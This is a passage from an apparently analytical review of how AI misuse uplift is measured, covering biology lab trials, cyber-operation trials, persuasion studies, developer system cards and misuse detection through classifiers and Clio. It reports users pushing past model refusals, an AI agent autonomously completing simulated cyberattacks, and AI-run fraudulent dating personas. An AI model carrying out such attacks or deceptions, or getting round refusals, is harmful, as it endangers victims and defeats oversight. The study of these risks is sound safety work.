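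Hong and colleagues registered a milestone for each task in advance and divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. Participants with chatbots were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. These leads are not 21 separate pieces of evidence, because the same people appear at successive steps and an early lead carries forward.

Partial progress can also mislead when the hardest step comes late. In the invented project, 40 out of every 100 people reach the halfway point without the model, and 2 of them finish. With the model, 20 more reach halfway. If those 20 are as able as the other 40, one more person finishes, but if they got that far only because of the model's help, there may be no additional successes. Researchers therefore need a reason to believe that the steps they count lead to the final outcome, and they should report that outcome even when hardly anyone achieves it.

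### Preregistration and analysis

Researchers preregister a trial by recording its design and planned analysis before they see the results, so readers can tell planned tests from ones added later. Hong and colleagues preregistered their trial and filed a detailed statistical plan before they learned which results belonged to which group. When few participants completed the tasks, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five tasks and labelled it post hoc, so readers know they can reasonably give it less weight.

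Dropouts complicate the analysis. In this trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues counted them as failures in their assigned groups, which preserves the balance that randomisation created. They also analysed the other 128 separately. The chatbot group's advantage on the cell-culture task had a P value of 0.059 with everyone included and 0.025 with only those 128, so it was statistically significant at the usual 5% level only when the dropouts were excluded.

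Analyzing all participants, including those who dropped out, estimates the effect of giving people access to a chatbot. An analysis of only those who stayed better reflects a persistent attacker, but it can be biased because having a chatbot may influence who gives up. The trial should report the analysis of all participants as its main result and include the other alongside it.

A non-significant result is not evidence that a model is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers state in advance the largest uplift they would tolerate and check whether the data rule out anything larger. Hong and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the uplift ratio in completing the core tasks ran from 0.24 to 2.62. This rules out a fivefold increase but not a doubling, so whether the result is reassuring depends on a limit that should have been set before the trial.

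### What goes wrong in practice

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts, of whom only 16 agreed to an interview. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of which randomly assigned people to work with or without a model. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A trial with 110 people split into two equal groups would have only about a 43% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 15%. Many of the studies needed fewer people, though, because they measured something more common than success at a hard misuse task.

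Only one of the interviewees worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little information about how developers run their own trials. The table lists six problems that came up, each with a remedy and a warning sign that researchers or readers could look for.

| Problem | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model changes mid-study | The same model starts refusing requests that it used to answer | Get the developer to keep one version available throughout |
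| The comparison group gets access to AI | Unexplained jumps in progress, or chatbot-like wording | Provide restricted computers, and let people admit cheating without penalty |
| AI skill is uneven | Some participants write detailed prompts and others barely use the model | Measure skill first, train everyone and randomise within skill levels |
| Expectations affect performance | One group works longer or gives up sooner | Record effort and expectations, and blind the graders |
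| The trial covers only part of the pathway | The report draws conclusions about a whole threat from one route | Name the untested routes and add tasks that cover them |
| Results age | Newer models or more experienced users have appeared | Date every claim and repeat the trial |

An expert on a cybersecurity study saw the first of these problems while the team was designing the experiment. A public model that had been able to run code and install software began refusing far more often, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If an update reaches everyone in the model group at once, the comparison between groups is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If the update reaches some participants before others, people in the model group no longer receive the same treatment.

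Cheating is a bigger problem here than in a drug trial, where the comparison group usually cannot get the drug. If 10% of the comparison group in the earlier example secretly used the model and benefited fully from it, the group's success rate would rise from 5% to 6%, and the trial would need about 180 people per group instead of 140. Short, closely supervised trials reduce cheating, but they give participants less time to learn how to use the model well.

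Expectations are harder to control because people who have a chatbot may work harder or trust it too much. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the internet-only group became more convinced between the second and eighth weeks that chatbots would have helped, while the chatbot group came to rate them as less helpful. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so a difference in motivation is less likely to have hidden a large effect.

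Repeating a trial for every new model is rarely practical, since researchers have to recruit new people each time. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to estimate how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run another trial when the prediction crossed a threshold, and do occasional checks in between. This method needs many comparable trials, but the nine public evaluations on their list used different tasks and measures. The gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results also suggests that a formula fitted to written tasks could fail badly on physical ones.

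### Watching people work

Some researchers doubt that large trials are the right goal. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue that people vary too much, and uplift is too hard to measure, for formal hypothesis tests to make sense. They would rather watch people closely and record their actions at each stage, including the number and type of mistakes.

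In a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology spent about three days trying to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had the internet alone. Four of the five with the model and three of the five without it completed all the stages within two attempts. The groups were far too small to show uplift, and staff had helped people who got stuck.

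The observations were more useful because they showed problems that a completion rate would have missed. In preparatory work, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could communicate by voice and video. It often told them to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. Some volunteers also found the voice distracting and went back to text. The o1 model seemed to avoid the red-button mistake, but its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that restricting instructions for specific equipment could limit misuse. For example, models could refuse to give them for common biology machines. These refusals would also affect students and other legitimate users.

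Some researchers recommend dividing a task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Everyone then reaches the later stages, and observers can see where the model helps. They also recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that there is room for the model to improve results. Because such tasks are hard to find, they suggest adding obstacles such as missing materials or mislabelled samples. These obstacles could make the study less realistic, because it would partly measure how well participants find planted faults.

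Their rule of thumb for sample size is based on the attacker's persistence. Someone with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure will make about 100 attempts on average, so even a 1% chance of success per attempt matters. They therefore suggest at least 100 people in the model group. But if the true success rate is 1%, a group of 100 has a 37% chance of producing no successes. Researchers would need about 300 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

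Researchers can measure uplift despite variation between people by randomising more participants. Without a large enough comparison group, an observer who sees a novice make a mistake while using a chatbot cannot tell whether the novice would have made it anyway. Observation is better at showing how a model helps or hinders, and it can reveal steps that the next trial should measure. Researchers can also combine the two. Hong and colleagues kept chat logs during their trial, which showed that on one task the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Chat logs don't record what people do with their hands, so a laboratory trial still benefits from observers.

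### What to disclose and what to withhold

Readers can judge these choices only if researchers report them. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that developers' reports often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a whole project.

STREAM was written for chemical and biological benchmarks, and its 28 criteria do not cover trials. An appendix gives provisional advice on trials, under which researchers should disclose:

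- how they chose the task and whether they consulted specialists
- whom they wanted to recruit, whom they recruited and how
- what size of effect the trial could detect
- how they prevented and monitored cheating
- participants' AI experience and any training they received
- which models and tools participants had, and whether safeguards were on

Under the 2026 guidelines, researchers should also publish the protocol, anonymised data for each participant, the analysis code, and study materials including AI prompts. They should disclose support from any company whose model they are testing, even if it was only free access. For each main claim, they should state the population and task, the kind of AI access, the estimated effect with its uncertainty, the comparison and the study period.

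The guidelines describe four levels of openness: disclosing what was done, sharing the materials, having an independent party verify them, and having others repeat the analysis or the study. According to the paper, nobody has tested whether following the guidelines improves research. Some teams will find the 33 requirements hard to meet, but the paper does not offer a less demanding version because strength in one area cannot make up for a gap in another.

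Sharing all the data from a misuse trial can be unsafe, because the best answers may amount to instructions for causing harm and the chat logs show which prompts produced them. STREAM proposes leaving hazardous details out of the public report and giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then adds a statement to the report. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly propose that government institutes hold confidential preregistrations and review the methods before data collection begins.

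Confidential review lets someone outside the company check the work, but other researchers cannot reanalyse the data, and the public has to trust the reviewer. In the guidelines, independent verification builds on open sharing, so a trial with secret materials could pass a thorough outside check and still fall short of the second level.

Much of what current reports omit would rarely help an attacker, including the sample size, the time limit, the number of dropouts and the type of comparison group. Four of the nine evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues listed did not give even the sample size.

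## What trials in biology, cyber operations and persuasion have found

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest of its kind. Of the 76 people with only the internet, 5 completed the three core tasks, compared with 4 of the 77 who also had chatbots. Because so few people succeeded, the trial could have missed a real benefit from the chatbots, so the important question is how large a benefit it rules out.

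### What the laboratory trial rules out

The success rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference of −1.4 percentage points. The textbook formula for the standard error of that difference gives

√(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of −1.4 gives a 95% confidence interval from −8.8 to +6.1 points. That formula is unreliable when only four or five people succeed. Hong and colleagues used a method that copes better with small counts, and their interval runs from −9.9 to +6.9. The choice matters because doubling the internet-only rate would add 6.6 points. The textbook interval excludes a doubling, and the better one doesn't.

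The trial does exclude percentage-point gains as large as people expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, or 21.6 points. In a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted a rise from 12% to 27%, or 15 points. Both are far above 6.9 points. But both rises are only slightly more than a doubling, which is within the trial's interval for the ratio of success rates, since that extends to 2.62. The forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed, but they may still have been right about how much chatbots multiply the success rate.

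The individual tasks look somewhat better for the chatbots. In the table, positive differences favour the chatbot group.

| Outcome | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | +4.2 (−8.6 to +16.9) | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | +13.6 (−1.8 to +28.1) | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 (−14.9 to +9.2) | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | +6.3 (−5.2 to +17.8) | 1.54 |
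| Measuring RNA | +3.8 (−5.6 to +13.4) | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks (cells, DNA, virus) | −1.4 (−9.9 to +6.9) | 0.79 |

Every interval includes zero. The best evidence of a benefit comes from the cell-growing task, where chatbot users succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed a median of three attempts instead of four. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several outcomes, so this could be a chance result.

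The study's post hoc statistical model of all five tasks estimates that chatbots multiply success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval. The estimated probability of any benefit is 85.5%.

The same model gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The direction reverses because the model is partly based on the assumption that chatbots have similar effects on different tasks, and chatbot users did better on four of the five. That approach is reasonable when data are sparse, but it is less convincing for assembling DNA, where the chatbots often gave wrong advice, which is a specific reason for them to be less useful. The figure of 1.4 is a fair best guess, but it depends too much on assumptions to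 count as a finding of uplift.

Participants started with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the Gemini 2.5 models, and several OpenAI models, including o3. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end. Some people barely used the chatbots, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image for analysis. But heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. That comparison is hard to interpret because people chose how much to use the chatbots, and someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help.

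### Large gains at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found much larger effects among 57 novices who worked through eight sets of biology tasks on a computer. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with models averaged 27.7%, and those with only the internet averaged 5.1%. On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, the scores were 41.3% and 10.4%. Across all the tasks, adjusted accuracy was just over 17% with models and about 5% with only the internet.

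In the study by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half when people had models, which is a large effect but smaller than the reported figure suggests. Zhang and colleagues describe people with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At 5% accuracy the odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053, and multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%. From the same starting point, the confidence interval for the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) corresponds to accuracy rising by a factor of 2.4 to 5.3.

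Different time limits weaken the comparison with experts. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices could spend up to 90 minutes on most questions of the same kinds. On the virology test, novices with models scored 27.7% and experts scored 22.2%, a difference that the extra time could plausibly explain.

The study also does not show that many hours of work with a model produce large gains. Its 13-hour limit applied to only one of the eight sets, a long virology problem, and the limits for the others ranged from an hour and a half to six hours. The virology problem was also the only set on which people with models did not do better. They scored 53.4%, and the comparison group scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave every participant the published paper that the problem was based on.

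According to the paper's summary, 89.6% of participants with models reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. But this figure comes from an automated search of participants' written comments for signs of difficulty, and is the share with none. People who struggled may not have written about it. The percentages also fit a total of 77, more than the number of people in the study, so they cannot be shares of participants. The same automated coding recorded model refusals in 22.1% of the comparison group, which had no models. The figure is therefore poor evidence that the safeguards failed or that they worked.

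### Why the two biology results differ

Both studies tested novices in 2025, so the gap between their results is surprising. It may be that chatbots help with written work but not with physical work, though the studies also differed in several other ways.

| | Laboratory trial | Computer study |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3, later GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 |
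| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off | In place |
| Time | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks | Up to 1.5 to 13 hours per task |
| Measure of success | Physical tests of what people made | Scores for answers and code |
| Success without models | 6.6% on the core sequence | About 5% accuracy |

Differences between the models explain very little of the difference in the trials' results. The models came from the same generation, and the laboratory group had the less restricted versions and, near the end, the newer ones. If the models were responsible, the laboratory trial should have found the larger effect.

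The strict outcome in the laboratory explains why hardly anyone succeeded, but not why chatbots made so little difference. The largest odds ratio on any individual task was about 1.8, for growing cells, still well below 4.16. A strict outcome could even have made the effect look bigger, because a chatbot that multiplied the success rate by 1.4 on each of three independent tasks would multiply the chance of completing all three by 1.4³ ≈ 2.7.

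Time probably matters more, because someone without a chatbot can catch up over eight weeks by making mistakes and trying again. The cell results fit this, since chatbot users were clearly faster but their lead in final success was less certain. In the computer study, the comparison group's scores barely improved as the hours passed. A novice can see that a batch of cells has failed but gets no such feedback from a wrong answer on a test.

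The evidence on physical work is mixed. Participants in the laboratory preferred videos to chatbots, which suggests that some skills are easier to learn by watching. But chatbot users had their largest lead in growing cells, the task that researchers had expected to depend heavily on skills usually learned from a mentor. They did no better than the others at assembling DNA, where one of the main difficulties was choosing the right materials from a list. Chatbot users requested materials sooner but were no more successful at requesting the correct ones, so some of the expected benefit was missing before the physical work began.

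The choice of tasks seems to be the best remaining explanation. Zhang and colleagues took most of their questions from benchmarks on which models already did well, so a novice could often ask for the answer and submit it. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. In the laboratory, people had to carry out many pieces of advice and lacked the knowledge to notice which were wrong. The comparison group's resources may also matter. A model added nothing on the long virology problem when everyone had the key paper, and it may have added little in the laboratory because good videos and manuals were already online.

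These findings are not conclusive, because neither study changed one factor at a time. In a better test, novices would write a laboratory plan and then carry it out, and researchers would randomly assign chatbot access separately for each stage. They could then see whether the benefit disappears during planning or during the lab work.

### Cyber operations

Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, found little sign of larger gains than novices made in the laboratory. A cyberattack can take place entirely on computers, so a cyber trial should have found larger gains if manual work were the main reason that the novices gained so little.

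RAND, an American research organisation, ran this trial for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, and half of them had AI tools. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours to work on simulated attacks, organised into three chains of increasingly difficult questions about networks, operating systems and software weaknesses.

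At every skill level, AI generally had no statistically significant effect on whether people completed a whole chain. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI, so the two groups' success rates on those chains cannot be compared in any detail. The results do show that 2025 chatbots could not enable most people to complete those attacks in a day.

On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues treat this as limited evidence that novices benefit more, which seems right. If the 157 participants had been split evenly across two skill levels and two conditions, with about 39 in each group, the 13-point gap between the gains would have a margin of error of roughly 30 points.

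Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and suggest that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to continue. Chatbot users in the biology laboratory also did better at starting tasks than at finishing them. Early help could increase the number of people who attempt attacks, even if they then get stuck. Some of them will go on practising long after a trial would have ended, and an eight-hour study can't measure how many.

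AI may also have saved time. Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but neither result was statistically significant. Both figures also exclude people who did not finish, and AI may have changed which people finished.

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those refused, or about a fifth of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-up attempts. Safeguards therefore slowed people down, but the trial had no group using unrestricted models, so it cannot show how many more attacks would have succeeded without safeguards. Hong and colleagues' trial ran with safety classifiers switched off, so the two trials are not directly comparable.

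### When the participant is the target

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, studied the people being persuaded. It compared AI systems with people who persuade others for a living or in competition. The AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

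The donations make this result more relevant to misuse than a survey of opinions would be. People can say they have changed their minds to please a researcher, or change them back the next day, but giving away money costs them something. The comparison with human persuaders is also a harder test than a comparison with no message, and it reveals more about marginal risk because human fraudsters and propagandists already exist.

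A persuasion trial measures only one step in a fraud. In an invented example, a fraudster contacts 1,000 people, 5% of them reply, and 2% of those who reply send money, leaving one victim. A system that is three times as persuasive would produce three victims. Tripling the reply rate would do the same, but a persuasion trial does not test this because participants have already agreed to take part. People may also be more suspicious of a stranger who asks for money than of a request in a university study.

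The result does not estimate uplift for operators, who would care about cost as well as persuasiveness. Hiring skilled people to hold thousands of conversations is expensive, while software can hold many at once. Even an AI system only as persuasive as an average canvasser could change which frauds are worth attempting.

### Developers' own trials

AI companies can test versions of their models that nobody else can use. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and people with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes.

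Anthropic contrasts this with a similar 2023 experiment by RAND, which found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without AI, and presents the change as a sign of how much models had improved. Better models probably explain part of the change. But participants in the RAND experiment used models with safeguards and had trouble with refusals, so the two experiments differed in more than the quality of the models.

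Anthropic also ran a laboratory trial in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic tasks. It found no evidence of uplift, and everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. The company took this as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle than many people assume, but the tasks may equally have been too easy to show a difference.

Anthropic then co-sponsored a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. This appears to be the trial by Hong and colleagues, who name the Forum and Sentinel Bio as funders. They say the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. They also published their analysis code and statistical plan, so the industry's involvement is less of a concern than it would be in an internal study.

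More recent developer trials have recruited experts. Anthropic publishes results from its trials in system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models. In the *System Card: Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), PhD-level participants with the model did 1.97 times as well on a virus reconstruction task as those with only the internet. The *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) covers trials with 33 PhD-level biologists. Participants averaged 64% of the available marks with AI and 37% without it, but no plan was fully viable.

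An older OpenAI study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested GPT-4 with 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students. The model was associated with accuracy gains of 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students on a ten-point scale, but neither gain was statistically significant. These results and Anthropic's lend some support to critics who think novices are the wrong people to test, although none of these expert trials involved laboratory work.

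It is also hard to judge danger from the marks given to plans. Suppose, unrealistically, that a plan has ten independent steps which must all be right, and that the average mark is the chance of getting each one right. If the average mark rose from 0.37 to 0.64, or 1.7 times as high, the chance of a working plan would become about 240 times as high, rising from about 1 in 21,000 (0.37¹⁰) to about 1 in 87 (0.64¹⁰), but nearly every plan would still fail. If instead nobody could get one of the steps right, the average mark could rise by the same amount without any more plans working. A system card therefore needs to report how often people completed the hardest steps, as well as their average marks.

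Outsiders have trouble checking these findings. The text of Anthropic's 2025 article does not give the number of participants in its planning trials. Other researchers cannot regrade the plans, which are unpublished, or repeat the trials without access to the model version that has no safeguards. They also cannot know whether a company ran other trials and left them out. Anthropic says that American and British government institutes have tested its models before release, but testing a model is not the same as auditing a company's own trial.

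How far to trust a developer's result depends partly on whether it helps or hurts the developer's business. Anthropic placed stricter protections on Opus 4 after its evaluations improved, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training. A company has less reason to invent a finding that makes its product harder to sell, although a reputation for powerful models also has commercial value. Outside verification matters more when a developer's trial supports releasing a model with fewer restrictions.

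### What the results support, and for how long

In trials, mid-2025 chatbots made novices much better at answering difficult biology questions. They added at most about 7 percentage points to the share of novices who completed the core laboratory tasks, though they could have doubled that share. Chatbots from the same period, with their safeguards on, rarely enabled people to complete the harder simulated cyberattacks within eight hours. These trials do not establish what skilled attackers could do, and companies' records of actual misuse are better evidence of that.

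RAND published the cyber result on 28 May 2026, and it was outdated within a month. On 25 June, RAND published Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues' *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), which retested the same challenges with Claude Code, a tool that lets a model carry out tasks on a computer for its user. Running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and intervened only to deal with stalled processes.

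Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. This is an inference, because no novices took part in the retest. The medical study by Bean and colleagues showed that people can do badly with a model that performs well alone. However, the inference is safer here because an agent, once given a goal, carries out the steps itself, which removes many of a novice's chances to go wrong.

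The retest has other limitations. In at least one case, an agent used progress that a different model had already made on the target. The simulated systems also had no defenders, whereas a real company might detect an intruder and respond, and its defenders can use AI too. These limitations affect how well the challenges represent real attacks, but they do not restore support for the earlier finding that the harder challenges were out of reach for people with AI.

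No published trial has repeated the biology laboratory work with novices and 2026 models. The original trial used Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and their contemporaries. By October 2026, developers had released successors to all the models named in these trials, including Claude Mythos Preview. Newer models may make less difference in biology than they did in cyber operations, because an agent can't grow cells without equipment. But chatbot users in the laboratory struggled partly because the models gave them the wrong sequences and materials, errors that a better model could correct without the user learning anything.

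Findings of uplift tend to stay useful longer than findings of no uplift. If novices gained from a 2025 model, they would probably gain at least as much from a stronger one with the same safeguards, unless the comparison group's tools had also improved. A finding of no uplift may not hold for a stronger model, as the cyber challenges showed. A developer who cites Hong and colleagues' trial as evidence that a current model is safe for novices would also need to show that the model is no more helpful in a laboratory than the ones tested in the trial.

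## Learning from misuse recorded on live AI services

AI companies hold records of real people trying to cause harm with current models. In trials, by contrast, students or professionals stand in for attackers, and the models are often outdated by the time the results appear. To learn from its records, a company has to pick out suspicious conversations from millions of ordinary ones, work out which accounts belong together, judge what the users intended and decide what to publish. Each step leaves out some cases, so the published ones may be quite unlike the misuse that occurred.

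### Why most flags are false alarms

The usual first step is a classifier, a program that scores each conversation and flags those that look harmful. Even an excellent classifier raises mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose that 100 out of 10 million conversations are malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It would flag

0.99 × 100 = 99 malicious conversations and

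0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000 innocent ones.

Only about 1% of the flags would be correct (99 ÷ 10,099). At five minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 840 hours to find the 99. A company that counted every flag as misuse would overstate the amount of misuse a hundredfold. Making the classifier catch every malicious conversation would add one correct flag, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 9,000 incorrect ones.

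Reviewers can also look for accounts with repeated flags. Suppose the 10 million conversations came from 500,000 accounts with 20 conversations each, and five of those accounts produced all 100 malicious conversations. If false alarms occurred at random, we would expect fewer than one innocent account to get three or more flags, while all five malicious accounts almost certainly would.

But false alarms affect some users more than others. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) report in *Clio* that Anthropic's classifiers often mistook the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures for harmful content, so a keen player might be flagged every week. An attacker who opened a new account for each conversation would never accumulate three flags on one account.

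### Grouping conversations without preset categories

Clio, a system Tamkin and colleagues built at Anthropic, groups conversations by topic without a preset list of categories, whereas classifiers look for harms that someone has already defined. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and a standard algorithm divides them into groups. A model then titles and describes each group and arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81.

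In one case, Clio grouped conversations from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own. Investigators then found that the accounts were working together, and the company removed them. A classifier that judged one conversation at a time would probably have missed the coordination.

When Anthropic studies general usage, Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group whose description still contains private information. The company switches off both protections when it looks for misuse, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. "Privacy-preserving" therefore describes Clio's general research better than its safety work. Even for general research, the evidence for privacy comes from tests rather than formal guarantees,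 which Tamkin and colleagues say are difficult to apply to such detailed descriptions. One audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final groups. A later paper, *CLIOPATRA* (2026), examines how someone could extract private information from Clio's output.

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 broad topics, then checked whether Clio put them under the right ones. It did 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, accuracy was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues think accuracy was lower partly because Claude was reluctant to write such material, which made the test conversations worse.

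These tests show little about how well Clio finds rare misuse. Every conversation in the second set was about a harmful subject, compared with 1 in 100,000 in the invented example. Claude also wrote the conversations, which may have made them easier for Clio to summarise, since Clio runs on Claude. More reassuringly, reviewers who checked 200 real conversations by hand judged 96% of the summaries accurate. When a summary of a long conversation left something out, it tended to keep the more harmful requests.

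A bigger obstacle is that grouping requires many similar conversations. A random sample of 1 million conversations from the invented service would contain about ten malicious ones, and the researchers' cost estimate assumes groups of about 100. The ten would probably be absorbed into a larger group about something else. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, which may be the most important case in biology.

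Clio can also expose weaknesses in the classifiers. The researchers had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups where the ratings and the classifiers disagreed. In one group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations. Some of the others may not have broken a rule, but real classifiers clearly can fall well short of the 99% in the example.

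### From accounts to people and intentions

Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on how Clio groups them. Staff investigate first, and one of their hardest tasks is working out who is behind an account. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes an account that drafted a grant application for research on dangerous viruses. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Investigators also linked nine accounts to a small Russian team developing software for armed drones, but the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

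The holder of a misused account is sometimes a victim. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes thieves who break into companies' cloud systems and use or resell the companies' access to AI models. In one case, a network of hijacked computers used a company's credentials to make millions of requests in about 24 hours before the credentials were cancelled. In the provider's records, these requests would have looked like a legitimate customer behaving strangely.

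Intent can be just as hard to see. According to Anthropic's September report, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and investigators could not recognise the fraud from any single exchange. They had to look at the whole operation, including code that hid certain features during app store review.

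### A year of banned accounts

With enough cases, investigators can look for trends. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose these from a larger set of banned accounts because they had enough detail to identify the attackers' methods. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. This gave 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account. People had used most of the accounts (560) to write malicious software with Claude, and only 54 to move through a network after breaking in.

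The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings of the threat actor, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the observed or potential impact. With this method, someone who had built working malware but had no known victim still gets a score above zero. Multiplying the ratings, as risk analysts often do, would give that person a zero. Adding them makes sense for a company deciding whom to investigate, but it also means, as Guru and colleagues say, that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

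The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that the population of attackers using AI is growing and moving towards riskier activities. If the 832 accounts were split evenly between the two periods, the 22.6-point increase would have a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Changes in how Anthropic found, chose and scored the accounts are harder to rule out.

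Better detection alone could produce the increase. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk attackers used Claude in each period, and Anthropic caught 20% of both groups in the first. Higher-risk attackers would make up a third of those caught (100 of 300). If Anthropic caught 51% of the higher-risk attackers in the second period and still 20% of the others, the higher-risk share would rise to 56% (255 of 455), even though the attackers had not changed. Guru and colleagues accept that improved detection may have contributed. The problem will be worse if they repeat the study, because Anthropic has since used the findings to focus its detection on high-scoring techniques.

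Selecting well-documented accounts could also have contributed to the increase. About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, which may leave a fuller record than a chat. If attackers switched to Claude Code during the year, more of the later accounts would have had enough detail to qualify, and their records would have shown more of each attack. Readers cannot check this because the article's text gives neither the total number of bans nor the number of accounts in each period. But the median number of techniques per account was 16 in both periods, which is some evidence that fuller records don't explain the increase.

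The scoring is also partly automated, since it draws on Anthropic's safety classifiers as well as other intelligence, though Guru and colleagues do not say that Claude assigned the scores. If Anthropic updated the classifiers during the year, the same behaviour might have scored higher at the end than at the start. A small drift could have a large effect if many accounts were near the boundary between low and medium risk. For example, if scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about 6 points would move the share from 33.5% to 56.1%. Anthropic could test for drift by having people who don't know the dates rescore a sample of accounts from both periods.

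There is some evidence that what attackers asked for really changed. Use of Claude to find accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, and use for phishing fell by 8.6%. These changes are much smaller than the change in risk scores, and detection could also have affected them. The study treats each account as one actor, so a gang with ten accounts could count ten times.

The data are good evidence that Anthropic is catching more attackers who use Claude inside victims' networks. They cannot show that the number of attackers is growing, and the jump from 33% to 56% does not measure how fast the danger is increasing. Anthropic's shorter summary, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), is more careful in places, describing the scores as "evidence consistent with" AI making attackers more dangerous.

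### The September 2026 cases

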